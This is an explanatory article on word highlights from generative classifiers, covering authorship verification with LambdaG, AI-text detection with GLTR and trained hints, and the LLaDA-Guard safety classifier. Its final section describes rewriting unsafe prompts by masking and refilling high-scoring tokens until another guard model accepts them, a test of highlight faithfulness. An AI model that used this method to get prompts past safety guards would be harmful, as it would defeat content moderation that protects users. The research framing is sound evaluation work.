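# Word highlights from generative text classifiers as aids to human reviewers

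## What a generative classifier is and what highlights are for

Word highlights mark a few words in a text to help a person judge an automatic verdict about it. For example, a content moderator at a rental site might see the message "Send your card number today and I will hold the flat" with the verdict "unsafe" above it and the words "card", "number" and "today" in yellow. The moderator must either uphold the verdict, which removes the message, or overturn it, which lets the message through. The sender may be a thief or a landlord who is careless about payment.

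The same arrangement suits any job in which a language model classifies text and a person makes the final decision, such as telling genuine reviews from fake ones or one author's prose from another's. Whether the highlights help depends partly on what the classifier computed and partly on what the person thinks they mean.

### From subwords to a verdict

Language models work on subwords. A program called a tokeniser cuts the text into pieces from a fixed list, the vocabulary, and replaces each piece with its number. Common words usually stay whole and rarer ones break up, so "cardholder" might become "card" and "holder". The model then turns the numbers into scores for its possible outputs. The raw score of an output is its logit. *Post-Training Quantization of Generative and Discriminative LSTM Text Classifiers* (Rahaman, Chang and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps from numbers to scores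 for a small text classifier.

Suppose the rental message gets a logit of 2.0 for "unsafe" and 0.5 for "safe". The softmax function converts logits to probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. The probability of "unsafe" is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65), or 0.82, which leaves 0.18 for "safe". The odds of "unsafe" are about 4.5 to 1. The natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, is 1.5, which is also the difference between the two logits. Log-odds of zero mean the two labels are equally likely, and negative log-odds mean "safe" is more likely.

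Log-odds matter for highlights because probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1. Lowering the log-odds of "unsafe" from 1.5 to -0.5 reduces its probability from 0.82 to 0.38, but an equal drop from 6 to 4 reduces it only from 0.998 to 0.982, a change most people would overlook on a screen.

### Three kinds of classifier

A discriminative classifier passes the text through an encoder, a network that condenses the whole text into one list of numbers. A small layer called the classification head then turns that list into one logit per label. The encoder is often BERT, an older language model used in much of the research on highlights.

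A verdict-token classifier is a language model that reads the text and predicts the label as its next token, without a separate classification head. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase "verdict token" for the output of guard models, the classifiers that screen what goes into and comes out of a chatbot. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (Kasa, Kasa and Negi, 2026) calls this kind of classifier "pseudo-generative", a term it also applies to models that fill in a hidden label. The model could produce thousands of other tokens instead of a label, but the experiments in *Same Text, Different Prediction* apply softmax to the candidate labels alone. A score of 0.82 from such a system therefore reflects how likely "unsafe" is relative to "safe" and ignores every other token the model might have produced.

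A fully generative classifier works in the opposite direction. The software puts a label in front of the text, measures how probable the text is under the model given that label, and repeats the measurement for each of the other labels. The probability of the text is a product with one factor per subword, and each factor depends on the label and on the subwords so far:

p(x | y) = p(x₁ | y) × p(x₂ | x₁, y) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂, y) × …

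Here x is the text and y the label. Bayes' rule turns this into what the moderator wants, the probability of the label given the text:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / p(x)

The term p(y), the prior, is how common the label is before anyone looks at this particular text. The term p(x) is the same for every label and has no effect on which one wins. With two labels, taking logarithms gives a sum:

log-odds of "unsafe" = [log p(x | unsafe) − log p(x | safe)] + log [p(unsafe) / p(safe)]

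The part in the first brackets is the log-likelihood ratio. Suppose a text has three subwords, with probabilities 0.02, 0.10 and 0.30 under "unsafe" and 0.01, 0.20 and 0.05 under "safe". The ratios are 2, ½ and 6. Their product is 6, so the log-likelihood ratio is the natural logarithm of 6, or 1.79. If the two labels are equally common, the probability of "unsafe" is 6/7, or 0.86. If only one message in a hundred is unsafe, the odds become 6 to 99 and the probability drops below 0.06. Researchers often leave out the prior, which treats the labels as equally common, so a reviewer who reads "86% unsafe" may be seeing a number that isn't adjusted for how rare unsafe messages are.

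Here, "generative classifier" covers both verdict-token and fully generative classifiers. A verdict-token classifier needs one pass through the model per text, while a fully generative one needs a pass for every label. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, trained several kinds of classifier from scratch on nine datasets and found that none was the most accurate overall. Among their largest models, fully generative ones beat the encoder when training examples were few, and a pseudo-generative one did best when examples were plentiful. For highlights, the most important difference is that a fully generative classifier produces a ratio for every subword as it computes its verdict, whereas a verdict-token classifier produces only label scores, so getting word scores takes extra work.

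### Scoring a word by leaving it out

An attribution is a number for how much one part of the input contributed to the model's score for a label. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, lists several families of methods for computing one, among them gradients (how fast the score changes as the input changes slightly) and simple stand-in models fitted around a single text. The simplest method is leave-one-out. Delete or mask a word, run the classifier again, and record the change:

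attribution of word i = score of the full text − score of the text without word i

Suppose the log-odds of "unsafe" for the rental message are 1.5. If deleting "card" lowers them to −0.2, the attribution of "card" is 1.7. If deleting "today" lowers them to 1.1, the attribution of "today" is 0.4. If deleting "flat" raises them to 1.8, its attribution is −0.3, which means "flat" counts against the verdict.

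Deleting a word leaves a broken sentence, and some researchers have worried that the classifier's response to broken sentences is a poor guide to its response to normal ones. One remedy is to replace the word with BERT's predictions of what could stand in its place and average the results. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, compared this remedy with plain deletion on three datasets and found no evidence that it was better. They also found that its attributions can depend very little on the classifier. In a sentence about hot air balloons, BERT predicts the missing word "hot" with a probability of 0.9997, so the replacement is nearly always the original word and the attribution is near zero. It stayed near zero even when the researchers scrambled the classifier's final layer.

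Plain deletion also works poorly when several words each suffice for the verdict, because removing any one of them changes almost nothing. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) gives the example of a short description of a patient with an acute stroke. The model was so sure of its answer that removing any single word moved the probability by less than 0.01, and filler words rose in the ranking. Shapley methods, which average a word's effect over many partial versions of the text, ranked the three main signs of stroke first, but they need many more runs of the model.

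### Influential words and borderline words

A designer who has word scores still has to decide what the highlights are for. They can show why the model reached its verdict by marking influential words, those with large attributions for or against it. They can also show where a close decision could go the other way by marking borderline words.

Influential words and borderline words overlap, but a message can have influential words and no borderline ones. In the rental message, "card" has an attribution of 1.7 and the verdict has log-odds of only 1.5, so deleting "card" flips the label to "safe". Deleting "today" does not. If the dividing line is at zero, deleting a word overturns an "unsafe" verdict exactly when the word's attribution, in log-odds, is larger than the log-odds of the verdict. If the message had started at 6 instead of 1.5, "card" could still have had an attribution of 1.7,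 but deleting it would have left the log-odds at 4.3 and the label at "unsafe".

The literature has no settled definition of "borderline". The nearest precedent is *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, in which Martens and Provost wanted to explain to advertisers and publishers why a classifier kept ads off a web page. Their explanation is a minimal set of words that changes the label when all of them are removed. For one page labeled "adult", the set was "welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "enter", "bdsm" and "adult". "Welcome" looked odd until the researchers recalled that adult sites often greet visitors with a notice about age. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, also searched for the fewest words whose removal would flip a decision. A related method, the counterfactual explanation, changes the text instead of cutting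 it. In the usual procedure, as described in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), a program swaps keywords, such as "terrible" for "great" in a film review, and tests whether the label changes.

Here a borderline word is one whose removal or replacement would change the label in a close case. The designer decides what counts as close. Many texts will have no such word. When Pham and colleagues deleted one token at a time, accuracy fell by between 1.1 and 4.9 percentage points depending on the dataset. When they deleted about half of the words at once, it fell by 16 to 26 points. These drops are an imperfect measure of how many labels flipped, since a flip from wrong to right cancels one from right to wrong. When no single word would change the label, the natural fallback is to highlight a set of words that would change it if removed together, as Martens and Provost do,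 though six marked words take more effort to review than one.

When two labels are nearly tied, the classifier's choice can also change for reasons unrelated to the words in the text. In the 2026 experiments, Kasa and colleagues kept the trained model and the text fixed and lowered only the numerical precision of the computation. About one percent of the labels from a fully generative classifier changed, while none from a discriminative one did. These rounding effects changed labels only where the two leading labels were nearly tied. Highlighting a "decisive" word in such a text makes a nearly arbitrary choice look well justified.

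"Borderline" can also describe a post that people disagree about. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied 20,148 social media posts, each labelled by three people as hateful, offensive or normal. Their "boundary cases" are posts whose annotators split between hateful and offensive. The annotators also marked the words behind their choices. In 58% of the pairs who chose different labels, at least half of the words marked by either person were marked by both, and some pairs marked exactly the same words. These pairs apparently agreed on the evidence but disagreed on where offence becomes hatred. In such cases, a highlight can direct a moderator to the right words without settling which label applies.

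### When a faithful highlight misleads

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what drove the model's output, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to a person. Researchers had often treated the two as one. A reviewer can judge only plausibility by reading the explanation, because judging faithfulness requires knowing how the model worked, and someone who already knew that would not need the explanation.

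Neither quality guarantees better decisions, which Sun treats as a third property, utility. Jacovi and Goldberg use an invented system to show that better decisions don't prove faithfulness either. The system highlights random content words when its classification is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use it will make better decisions because they learn to trust it when the highlights look sensible, but the highlights don't show what drove the model's classifications.

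A highlight can be perfectly faithful and still make decisions worse, because it shows the model's actual grounds, and those are bad when the model is wrong. Li and colleagues collected words that pulled a sentiment classifier away from the right label. Two of them, from favourable reviews, were "lacks" in "what it lacks in originality it makes up for in intelligence" and "skip" in "skip work to see it at the first opportunity". If such a classifier returned "negative" and the interface highlighted "lacks", the highlight would correctly show the source of the error. A reviewer who reread the whole sentence would probably catch the mistake, but one in a hurry would see a negative word that fits the label and agree with it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises a similar concern about explanations that language models write for their own answers, which people often find persuasive even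 when the answer is wrong.

Over-reliance is accepting the model's verdict when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. A highlight that only makes verdicts more convincing reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 flagged messages. Without highlights, a moderator accepts 70 of the 80 right verdicts and 8 of the 20 wrong ones, which makes 82 correct decisions (70 acceptances and 12 rejections). With highlights, the moderator accepts 76 of the right verdicts and 16 of the wrong ones, and the total falls to 80. This could happen even if every highlight were faithful. To raise the total, highlights have to increase acceptances of right verdicts by more than they increase acceptances of wrong ones.

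## Who wrote this text: highlights in authorship analysis and AI-text detection

Forensic linguists sometimes have to judge whether the person who wrote a set of known emails also wrote an anonymous threat, a task known as authorship verification. *Grammar as a behavioral biometric* (Nini, Halvani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this task called LambdaG, which works as a fully generative classifier with two labels, "this author" and "someone else". It gives every word a score without a separate attribution step, and these scores add up to the score on which the verdict is based.

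### From word scores to a verdict on authorship

LambdaG first hides the topic, because two texts on the same subject can seem to share an author. The program POSNoise keeps punctuation and function words such as "the", "over" and "so", and replaces most other words with a symbol for their part of speech. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (Barlow, Nini and Manino, 2026) gives the example of "the cow jumped over the moon", which becomes "the N V over the N", with N for noun and V for verb. Each word, symbol or punctuation mark in the masked text is a token.

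The software then builds a grammar model from the candidate author's known writing. This is a much simpler thing than a modern language model. It counts short sequences of tokens and uses the counts to estimate how probable each token is after the ones before it, looking back at most nine tokens within the sentence. The software also builds 100 reference models, each from a random sample of other people's sentences as large as the candidate's own sample. A token's score is the average log-ratio of its probability under the candidate's model to its probability under the reference models:

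λ(tₖ) = (1/r) × Σⱼ log [ P(tₖ | earlier tokens; A) / P(tₖ | earlier tokens; Rⱼ) ]

Here tₖ is the token in position k, A is the candidate's model, Rⱼ is one of the reference models and r is the number of reference models. A positive score favours the candidate. The raw score of the disputed text is the sum of λ over all its tokens.

Suppose there is only one reference model and the probabilities for the masked sentence are as follows:

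| Token | Candidate's model | Reference model | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| N | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| V | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.22 |
| over | 0.06 | 0.01 | 1.79 |
| the | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| N | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 |

The log-ratios add up to 1.97, which is the natural logarithm of 7.2. The sentence is therefore 7.2 times as probable under the candidate's model as under the reference model, and most of the difference comes from "over".

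Over a whole document, these sums become too large to take literally. A raw score of 60 would mean that the text is about 10²⁶ times as probable under the candidate's model. Barlow and colleagues found many raw scores between 50 and 100 and one above 3,300. They suspect that repetition is the cause, since the sum counts the tenth use of a favourite phrase as heavily as the first. A forger could exploit this. When Jamie Starbuck impersonated his wife Debbie, he copied her habit of using semicolons and used even more of them than she did. Each semicolon could have raised the score for Debbie and appeared on an analyst's screen as further evidence.

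The usual remedy is calibration. The researchers run LambdaG on pairs of texts whose authorship they already know and fit a logistic regression, which shifts and rescales the raw scores:

calibrated score = α + β × raw score

If α were −0.2 and β were 0.05, a raw score of 60 would become 2.8, or odds of about 16 to 1 for the same author if both hypotheses were equally likely beforehand. Calibrated scores above zero count as "same author". Nini and colleagues measured the effect of calibration with a penalty that is 0 for perfect evidence and 1 for useless evidence. Before calibration the penalty was between 1.6 and 18.0, depending on the collection of texts, so the raw scores were worse than useless as measures of the strength of the evidence. After calibration it was between 0.25 and 0.89.

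Calibration needs labelled texts that resemble the case, which can be hard to find for something like a threat. Barlow and colleagues therefore tried two corrections that don't need such texts. One divides the raw score by the square root of the number of tokens. The other multiplies the raw score by the share of tokens that occur only once in the text, and it beat logistic regression in about 45% of tests.

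None of these adjustments changes which words stand out, because each multiplies all the token scores in a document by the same number, and α is not tied to any particular word. The colours can therefore look identical before and after calibration, even though the evidence has gone from extremely strong to modest. An analyst needs to see the calibrated score next to the colours. That score is only a likelihood ratio. In a trial, the court supplies the prior odds from the other evidence, and the expert must not state how probable it is that the defendant wrote the text.

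### What the analyst sees

Nini and colleagues tested LambdaG on twelve collections of English texts. In half of the test cases, the texts being compared had the same author, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Accuracy ranged from 70.5% on news articles, which editors often revise before publication, to 95.5% on chat logs. Compared with seven other methods, LambdaG came first on seven collections and second on four. Hiding the topic improved its accuracy on every collection, by between 0.5 and 8 percentage points.

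A larger model doesn't guarantee a better result. The survey *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023) describes a similar approach in which a separate copy of GPT-2, an early large language model, learns each author's style. The text is then attributed to the author whose copy predicts it best on average. This approach did better than simple counts of short sequences on one collection of texts but worse on another.

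LambdaG ranks the sentences of the disputed text by score and colours tokens in three shades of red, depending on how far their scores are above the document's average. The lightest shade marks tokens more than half a standard deviation above the average, and the darkest marks those more than two standard deviations above it. Because the scale is relative to the document, almost any text will have some red, including one that the candidate did not write. Tokens that count against the candidate have no separate colour, so the display is better for finding support for a match than for finding reasons to doubt it.

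The colours are a starting point for the analyst, who is meant to look up the marked sequences in the other texts and work out why they scored highly. In one set of chat logs, the colours drew attention to the ordinary-looking phrase "she didn't" at the start of a message. Only two other authors in the collection used the phrase, and neither began a sentence with it, although "she" occurred 417 times. In a forum post, the telling construction was "get … to do what", which the researchers noticed only after searching by hand.

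Nini and colleagues report that their study involved no human participants, so their accuracy figures are for the software alone. They did not test analysts on the same cases with and without the coloured text. It is therefore unknown whether the colours help an analyst catch the software's mistakes, such as the roughly three in ten cases it gets wrong on news articles.

### Evidence lands on the word that completes a pattern

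LambdaG's token scores add up exactly to the total score, but each one depends on the preceding tokens, so a token's score can reflect a pattern that began several words earlier.

One of Nini and colleagues' examples is a Yelp review containing "so i cant say", in which the token "cant" stands out strongly. The whole sequence of "so", a pronoun and "cant" distinguishes the author, because only one other author in the collection used it. The missing apostrophe is part of this evidence, but a reader might mistake it for the full explanation.

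Suppose "so" and "i" are equally probable under both models, while "cant" after "so i" is 20 times as probable under the candidate's model. The token scores are then 0, 0 and 3.0. If deleting "so" lowers the ratio for "cant" to 1.5, the score for "cant" drops to 0.4. The leave-one-out attribution of "so" is therefore 2.6, even though its token score is zero. If deleting "cant" removes its full 3.0 and changes nothing else, the two attributions add up to 5.6, almost twice the total score of 3.0. Leave-one-out attributions reveal an earlier word's role, which token scores can hide, but they count shared evidence twice and so don't divide the total exactly as token scores do.

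Modern language models that predict text from left to right have the same limitation. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) gives the example of the word "rises", which is very likely after "The Sun also" and almost impossible after "The Sun is". A highlight based on the probability of "rises" would mark that word, even though "also" made it likely.

Scoring each token several times, with more or less of the preceding text, can help locate the cause of its score. Sun and Cai (2026) do this to detect AI text in *Token-Level Likelihood-Array Regression for Membership Inference and AI-Generated Text Detection*. For the fifth token, for example, they compute the log-probability given the previous four tokens, then the previous three, two and one. If the value jumps when one more token is included, that token probably matters. They use the results to classify whole texts rather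 than to choose highlights, and found that the shorter contexts added information that the full context lacked. The method takes a lot of computation, though, because a 200-token text has 19,900 such values.

A forensic analyst has time to search for the beginning of a pattern, but a moderator with a few seconds per message probably doesn't. A left-to-right likelihood ratio that separates safe messages from unsafe ones could therefore direct the moderator's attention to the wrong word.

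### Colouring text by how predictable it is

Authorship verification compares a text with a sample of the candidate's writing. Someone checking whether a language model wrote a text often has no such sample, and unaided judgement is poor. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments with 4,600 participants in which accuracy was 50 to 52%, and other work in which training raised it only to about 55%. People who use language models for writing every day do much better. Expertise may also explain a result in *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026), where one informed reader correctly judged 108 of 120 research article introductions, some of which had coloured highlights marking the steps of the argument.

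The best-known early attempt to help ordinary readers spot machine-generated text was *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019). The tool is based on the assumption that text generators mostly choose words they rank as most likely, while people more often choose unexpected ones. At each position, a language model ranks every possible next token, and GLTR colours the actual token green if it ranked in the top 10, yellow in the top 100, red in the top 1,000 and purple otherwise. A page with a lot of green and yellow and hardly any purple suggests that a machine wrote it. Hovering over a word shows the model's top five predictions.

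GLTR's colours show only how predictable each word is to one model, whereas LambdaG's come from comparing two explanations of the text. A green "the" is weak evidence either way, because people and machines both write "the" where a model would expect it. The evidence is in the overall mix of colours, which the reader has to weigh without a verdict from the tool. In one comparison, human-written articles used words outside GPT-2's top 100 predictions about 2.4 times as often as machine-written ones.

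Gehrmann and colleagues tested the tool on 35 volunteers from a university class on language processing. The students first had 90 seconds to decide which of five texts were real, without colours. After a short tutorial on the colours, they judged another five texts with the colours shown. Each set contained two texts from GPT-2, one from the *Washington Post*'s automatic news writer and two from the *New York Times*. Accuracy rose from 54.2% without the colours to 72.3% with them.

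The colours probably caused some of this improvement, but how much is unclear from this design. Students always worked without the colours first, so practice and the tutorial may have helped too, and no group saw random colours for comparison. Three of every five texts were fake, so a student who called everything fake would have scored 60%. Without the colours, students trusted 56% of the texts although only 40% were real. A tutorial that just made them more suspicious could have raised their accuracy.

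The result is now mainly of historical interest. In *Show, Don't TELL*, Creo and Ranganath (2026) compared 16 detectors on 5,000 texts. They measured the probability that a detector scores a random AI text above a random human one, which is 0.5 for guessing. A score based on token ranks, the kind of information GLTR displays, reached 0.757, while their own detector, TELL, reached 0.927. Human writing can also be predictable. In 2023, news outlets reported that detectors were labelling the US Constitution as AI-generated. A model that has memorised a famous document will predict most of its words, so GLTR would presumably colour much of it green.

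TELL marks passages and gives a written reason for each, such as a contradiction that a careful human writer would have avoided. Its explanations won 72.3% of comparisons on qualities such as concreteness and plausibility, but this may not mean that they improve people's decisions. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) tested three older methods by asking participants to predict a detector's verdicts before and after seeing explanations of how it worked on other texts. Participants rated LIME, which uses a simple stand-in model, as the most useful method, but their predictions were 13% worse after they had seen its explanations. Neither of the other two methods significantly improved predictions.

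### Explanations trained on people's decisions

If people's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to its usefulness, explanations can instead be trained on the decisions people make after reading them. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this for short social media posts in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*. The human posts came from Reddit and predated ChatGPT's release. GPT-5.4 summarized each one, then wrote a new post of similar length from the summary.

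The explanations were lists of two to six hints below the post, each beginning "Look for". A hint might mention a feature, such as long paragraphs, or quote a few words as an example. The interface showed no verdict and did not colour any words in the post. The quoted words served partly as highlights but, unlike coloured words, came with a description of what to notice.

The researchers collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, who saw hints written by leading language models. Only 51.3% of the decisions were correct. The researchers used these decisions to train a simulator, a small model that predicts how likely people are to answer "AI" for a given post and set of hints. They then trained a language model, Qwen 3.6, to write hints that raised the simulator's predicted chance of a correct answer.

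In the final experiment, 1,277 new participants made 14,789 decisions about 678 posts. Each person saw either no hints or hints from one of six sources. The five baselines included an untrained Qwen 3.6, a version trained to classify posts correctly, and a version trained on people's preferences between explanations. The percentages are estimates that adjust for differences between participants and between posts.

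| Aid | All posts | Human posts | AI posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 50.2% | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| Five baseline explanations | 51.2–55.2% | 59.9–63.3% | below 50% |
| Explanations trained on human decisions | 63.8% | 66.7% | 60.8% |

The baselines helped people recognise human posts, but people still scored below chance on AI posts, probably because the baselines' hints usually pointed towards a human author regardless of who wrote the post. For an AI post with the phrase "pumped but pretty nervous too", one hint might highlight the informal emotional words, which suggest a person, while another might highlight the neatly balanced contrast, which suggests a machine. GPT-5.4 judged that 81.4% of the trained hints for AI posts pointed towards AI, compared with less than 40% for every baseline.

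This makes the trained hints look rather like verdicts. A participant who ignored the text of the AI posts and followed the direction of the hints would have judged about 81% of those posts correctly, compared with the 60.8% that people achieved. The baseline model trained to classify posts was right 85.6% of the time on its own. The trained hints clearly improved human judgement, but people using them were still much less accurate than that model.

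Participants were assigned at random, but the conditions were not all online at the same time and ranged in size from 38 to 350 participants, which somewhat weakens the comparison. But trained hints also had an advantage on another task, in which participants guessed whether a Democrat or a Republican had given a speech in the US Congress. Accuracy was 50.7% with the speech alone, 51.2% with hints from a prompted model and 61.7% with trained hints.

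Training on preferences was much less effective. Participants preferred the resulting hints to hints from the original models 62.2% of the time, but people who used the preferred hints were right in only 54.3% of their decisions.

Shu and colleagues also tried replacing the human volunteers with a language model, Qwen 3.6, which they prompted to answer as a participant would. With the original hints, it was right 76.4% of the time, whereas people had scored 51.3%. The researchers suggest that the model already knew how to recognise AI text, so its success revealed little about whether the hints would help someone who didn't. Real participants scored 55.2% with hints trained on the model's decisions, which was the best baseline result but more than 8 points below the score with hints trained on human decisions. Testing highlights on simulated reviewers may therefore give misleading results.

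Even the simulator built from real decisions overestimated how accurate people would be with the hints optimized for it. It predicted 71.2% accuracy, but the observed figure was 63.7%.

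## LLaDA-Guard: a safety classifier that asks which label better explains the text

In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek and colleagues present LLaDA-Guard, a fully generative classifier like LambdaG, but for content moderation. It classifies either a user's prompt to a chatbot or the chatbot's response.

### Scoring a text by reconstructing it

The score is the log-likelihood ratio of "unsafe" to "safe", given the context in which the text appears:

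s = log p(x | c, unsafe) − log p(x | c, safe)

Here x is the text being judged and c is its context, which is empty when x is a prompt. When x is a response, c is the prompt it answers, so the score compares how likely the response is under each label, given that prompt. A positive score means "unsafe".

A left-to-right language model can compute each of these log-probabilities exactly in one pass. LLaDA-Guard can only estimate them, because its base model, LLaDA, is a masked diffusion model, which doesn't process text from left to right. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained LLaDA by hiding a random share of the tokens in each text, from almost none to all, and having the model predict the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides.

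To judge a text, the software hides some of its tokens at random, measures how well the model predicts them under each label, and repeats this with other random choices:

ℓ(x | c, y) = (1/K) × Σₖ (n/mₖ) × Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | visible tokens, c, y)

K is the number of random masks, n is the number of tokens in the text, and mₖ is the number of tokens that mask k hides. The inner sum covers only the hidden tokens, and the factor n/mₖ scales it up to the length of the whole text. By default, LLaDA-Guard uses three masks per label, each hiding 15% of the tokens.

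Suppose a message has 20 tokens and a mask hides three of them. Their log-probabilities are −1.0, −2.0 and −0.5 under "unsafe" and −1.2, −2.5 and −0.4 under "safe". The totals are −3.5 and −4.1, which become −23.3 and −27.3 after multiplying by 20/3. From this one mask, the score is 4.0. The sigmoid function converts it to a probability, assuming that the two labels are equally common:

p(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ) = 0.98

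A difference of only 0.6 on three tokens has produced near certainty, and another mask might give a very different answer. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) reports that estimating a text's log-likelihood accurately takes at least 256 samples when the share of hidden tokens varies. LLaDA-Guard keeps this share fixed, which should help a lot, since *Improving Reasoning for Diffusion Language Models via Group Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2025) traces most of the noise to varying it. Using the same masks for both labels should also help. *LLaDA 1.5* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for comparing two models on the same text, where sharing masks makes the difference between the two estimates less noisy if they tend to rise and fall together.

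When the share of hidden text is fixed, the score measures how well each label helps the model fill small gaps with about 85% of the text visible. It no longer strictly estimates the probability of the whole text, so scores have to be checked against actual outcomes before 0.98 can be read as a probability.

### A two-part training loss

Lek and colleagues trained LLaDA-Guard on 40,000 examples from two public safety datasets. The training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, has two parts:

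L = L_mod + λ × L_gen

L_mod = −log p(unsafe) if the text is unsafe, or −log p(safe) if it is safe

L_gen = −ℓ(x | c, correct label)

The first part penalises wrong verdicts, especially confident ones. With a score of 4.0, the penalty is 0.02 if the text is unsafe and 4.02 if it is safe. The penalty depends only on the gap between the two log-likelihoods, so it is the same for −23.3 and −27.3 as for −223.3 and −227.3, even though the model predicts the text very poorly under both labels in the second case. The second part corrects this by rewarding good predictions of the text under its correct label. The number λ sets how much the second part counts.

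The first half of LLaDA-Guard's training objective is the usual loss for a discriminative classifier, applied to a generative score. This makes LLaDA-Guard a hybrid of the two approaches, and that half of the objective rewards using any cue that separates the labels, including misleading ones.

### Comparison with verdict-token guards

Lek and colleagues compared LLaDA-Guard with 12 verdict-token guards on six datasets of prompts and responses. They measured F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of flagged texts that are unsafe with the share of unsafe texts that the guard flags. They also measured calibration error, the average gap between a guard's confidence and how often it is right. Finally, they measured accuracy on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look unsafe, such as "how to kill a mosquito".

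| Guard model | Average F1 | Calibration error | Accuracy on PHTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 84.91 | 0.0875 | 87.92% |
| WildGuard | 84.83 | 0.1091 | 77.03% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 82.75 | 0.1384 | 80.21% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 78.05 | 0.0951 | 94.80% |

LLaDA-Guard's lead over WildGuard in F1 is negligible, and it came first on only two of the six datasets. Qwen3Guard was slightly better at ranking unsafe texts above safe ones. LLaDA-Guard matches the best guards on F1, and its clearer advantages over them are more accurate confidence and fewer false alarms. Llama Guard 3 raised even fewer false alarms on PHTest, but it did worse on the mixed datasets.

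Some of these advantages may have little to do with generative scoring. When the researchers moved the harmful part of a prompt to different positions in harmless filler, LLaDA-Guard's accuracy barely changed, while several left-to-right guards did much worse if the harmful part came early. Reading in both directions might be enough to keep accuracy stable. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) describes a discriminative guard that also reads in both directions and never scores the text itself.

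To isolate the effect of generative scoring, Lek and colleagues used the same trained model to predict the verdict token directly. Average F1 across five datasets fell by about four points. But they had trained the model to reconstruct texts, which put it at a disadvantage when predicting verdicts. A fairer comparison would be with a copy of LLaDA trained to predict verdicts from the start.

In another test, more relevant to highlights, the researchers paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. The unsafe prompt raised the share of responses flagged as unsafe by 6 percentage points for LLaDA-Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 42 for Qwen3Guard. If a guard flags a response because of its prompt, highlights within the response will point a reviewer to words that aren't the problem. NemoGuard and ShieldGemma, which use separate instructions for prompts and responses,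 had increases below one point, so generative scoring isn't the only way to limit this effect.

### Finding the risky words

LambdaG's result is the sum of scores for every token, but LLaDA-Guard by default scores only the tokens hidden by its masks. If three independent masks each hide 15% of the tokens, about 61% of the tokens are never hidden (0.85³ = 0.61) and affect the score only as context for the others.

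Lek and colleagues therefore find risky words by masking one token at a time and recording how far the score drops, a method called leave-one-out. Masking works better for LLaDA than deletion does for most classifiers, because LLaDA was trained throughout on text with masked tokens and the rest of the sentence stays intact.

The method takes a lot of computation. With three masks for each of two labels, a verdict requires six passes through the model, so scoring every token of a 50-token prompt takes 306 passes, counting the original verdict. The random masks also add noise, so a small drop in score may reflect which tokens happened to be hidden. When a verdict is close, this noise could make an ordinary word look borderline. A designer could reduce the noise by using more masks or reusing the same ones throughout. The software would still have to merge the token scores into word scores before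 displaying them.

### Rewriting as a test of the highlights

If the method finds the words that make a prompt unsafe, replacing those words should make the prompt safe. Lek and colleagues tested this on prompts from three datasets. They masked the highest-ranked tokens and used LLaDA-Guard to fill the gaps under the label "safe". If another guard, Qwen3Guard 8B, still classified the new prompt as unsafe, they masked and refilled more tokens, repeating this up to a set limit. In one example, "describe the best ways to cause the end of the world" became "describe the best ways to understand the concept of the universe".

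For comparison, the researchers also chose tokens by attention, a measure of how much a model draws on each token when it produces a verdict. They did this with LLaDA-Guard and all the other guards. The table shows the average share of prompts that the judge accepted at the lowest and highest of five limits.

| How the tokens were chosen | Lowest limit | Highest limit |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard, leave-one-out | 37.6% | 60.7% |
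| LLaDA-Guard, attention | 21.3% | 53.0% |
| WildGuard, attention | 14.0% | 52.1% |

The results at the lowest limit matter most for highlights, since an interface can mark only a few words. At that limit, leave-one-out did far better than attention in the same model, which suggests it is better at ranking the most important tokens first. At the highest limit, LLaDA-Guard's attention was hardly better than WildGuard's. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from the leave-one-out method, though the researchers did not try it on the other guards.

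The headline figure of 60.7% is also uncertain, because the rates for the three datasets (99.0%, 55.0% and 17.0%) average 57.0%. The spread between datasets is much larger than this discrepancy. Even the least successful way of choosing tokens made 77% of prompts acceptable on the easiest dataset, while no method exceeded 17% on the hardest.

In the test, replacing the marked tokens often changed another model's verdict, which is some evidence that the scores are not just a quirk of LLaDA-Guard. Lek and colleagues did not report a control run with randomly chosen tokens, so it is unclear how much of the success comes from refilling a prompt with safer text, whichever words are replaced. LLaDA-Guard also did all of the refilling, which may have favoured its own choice of tokens.

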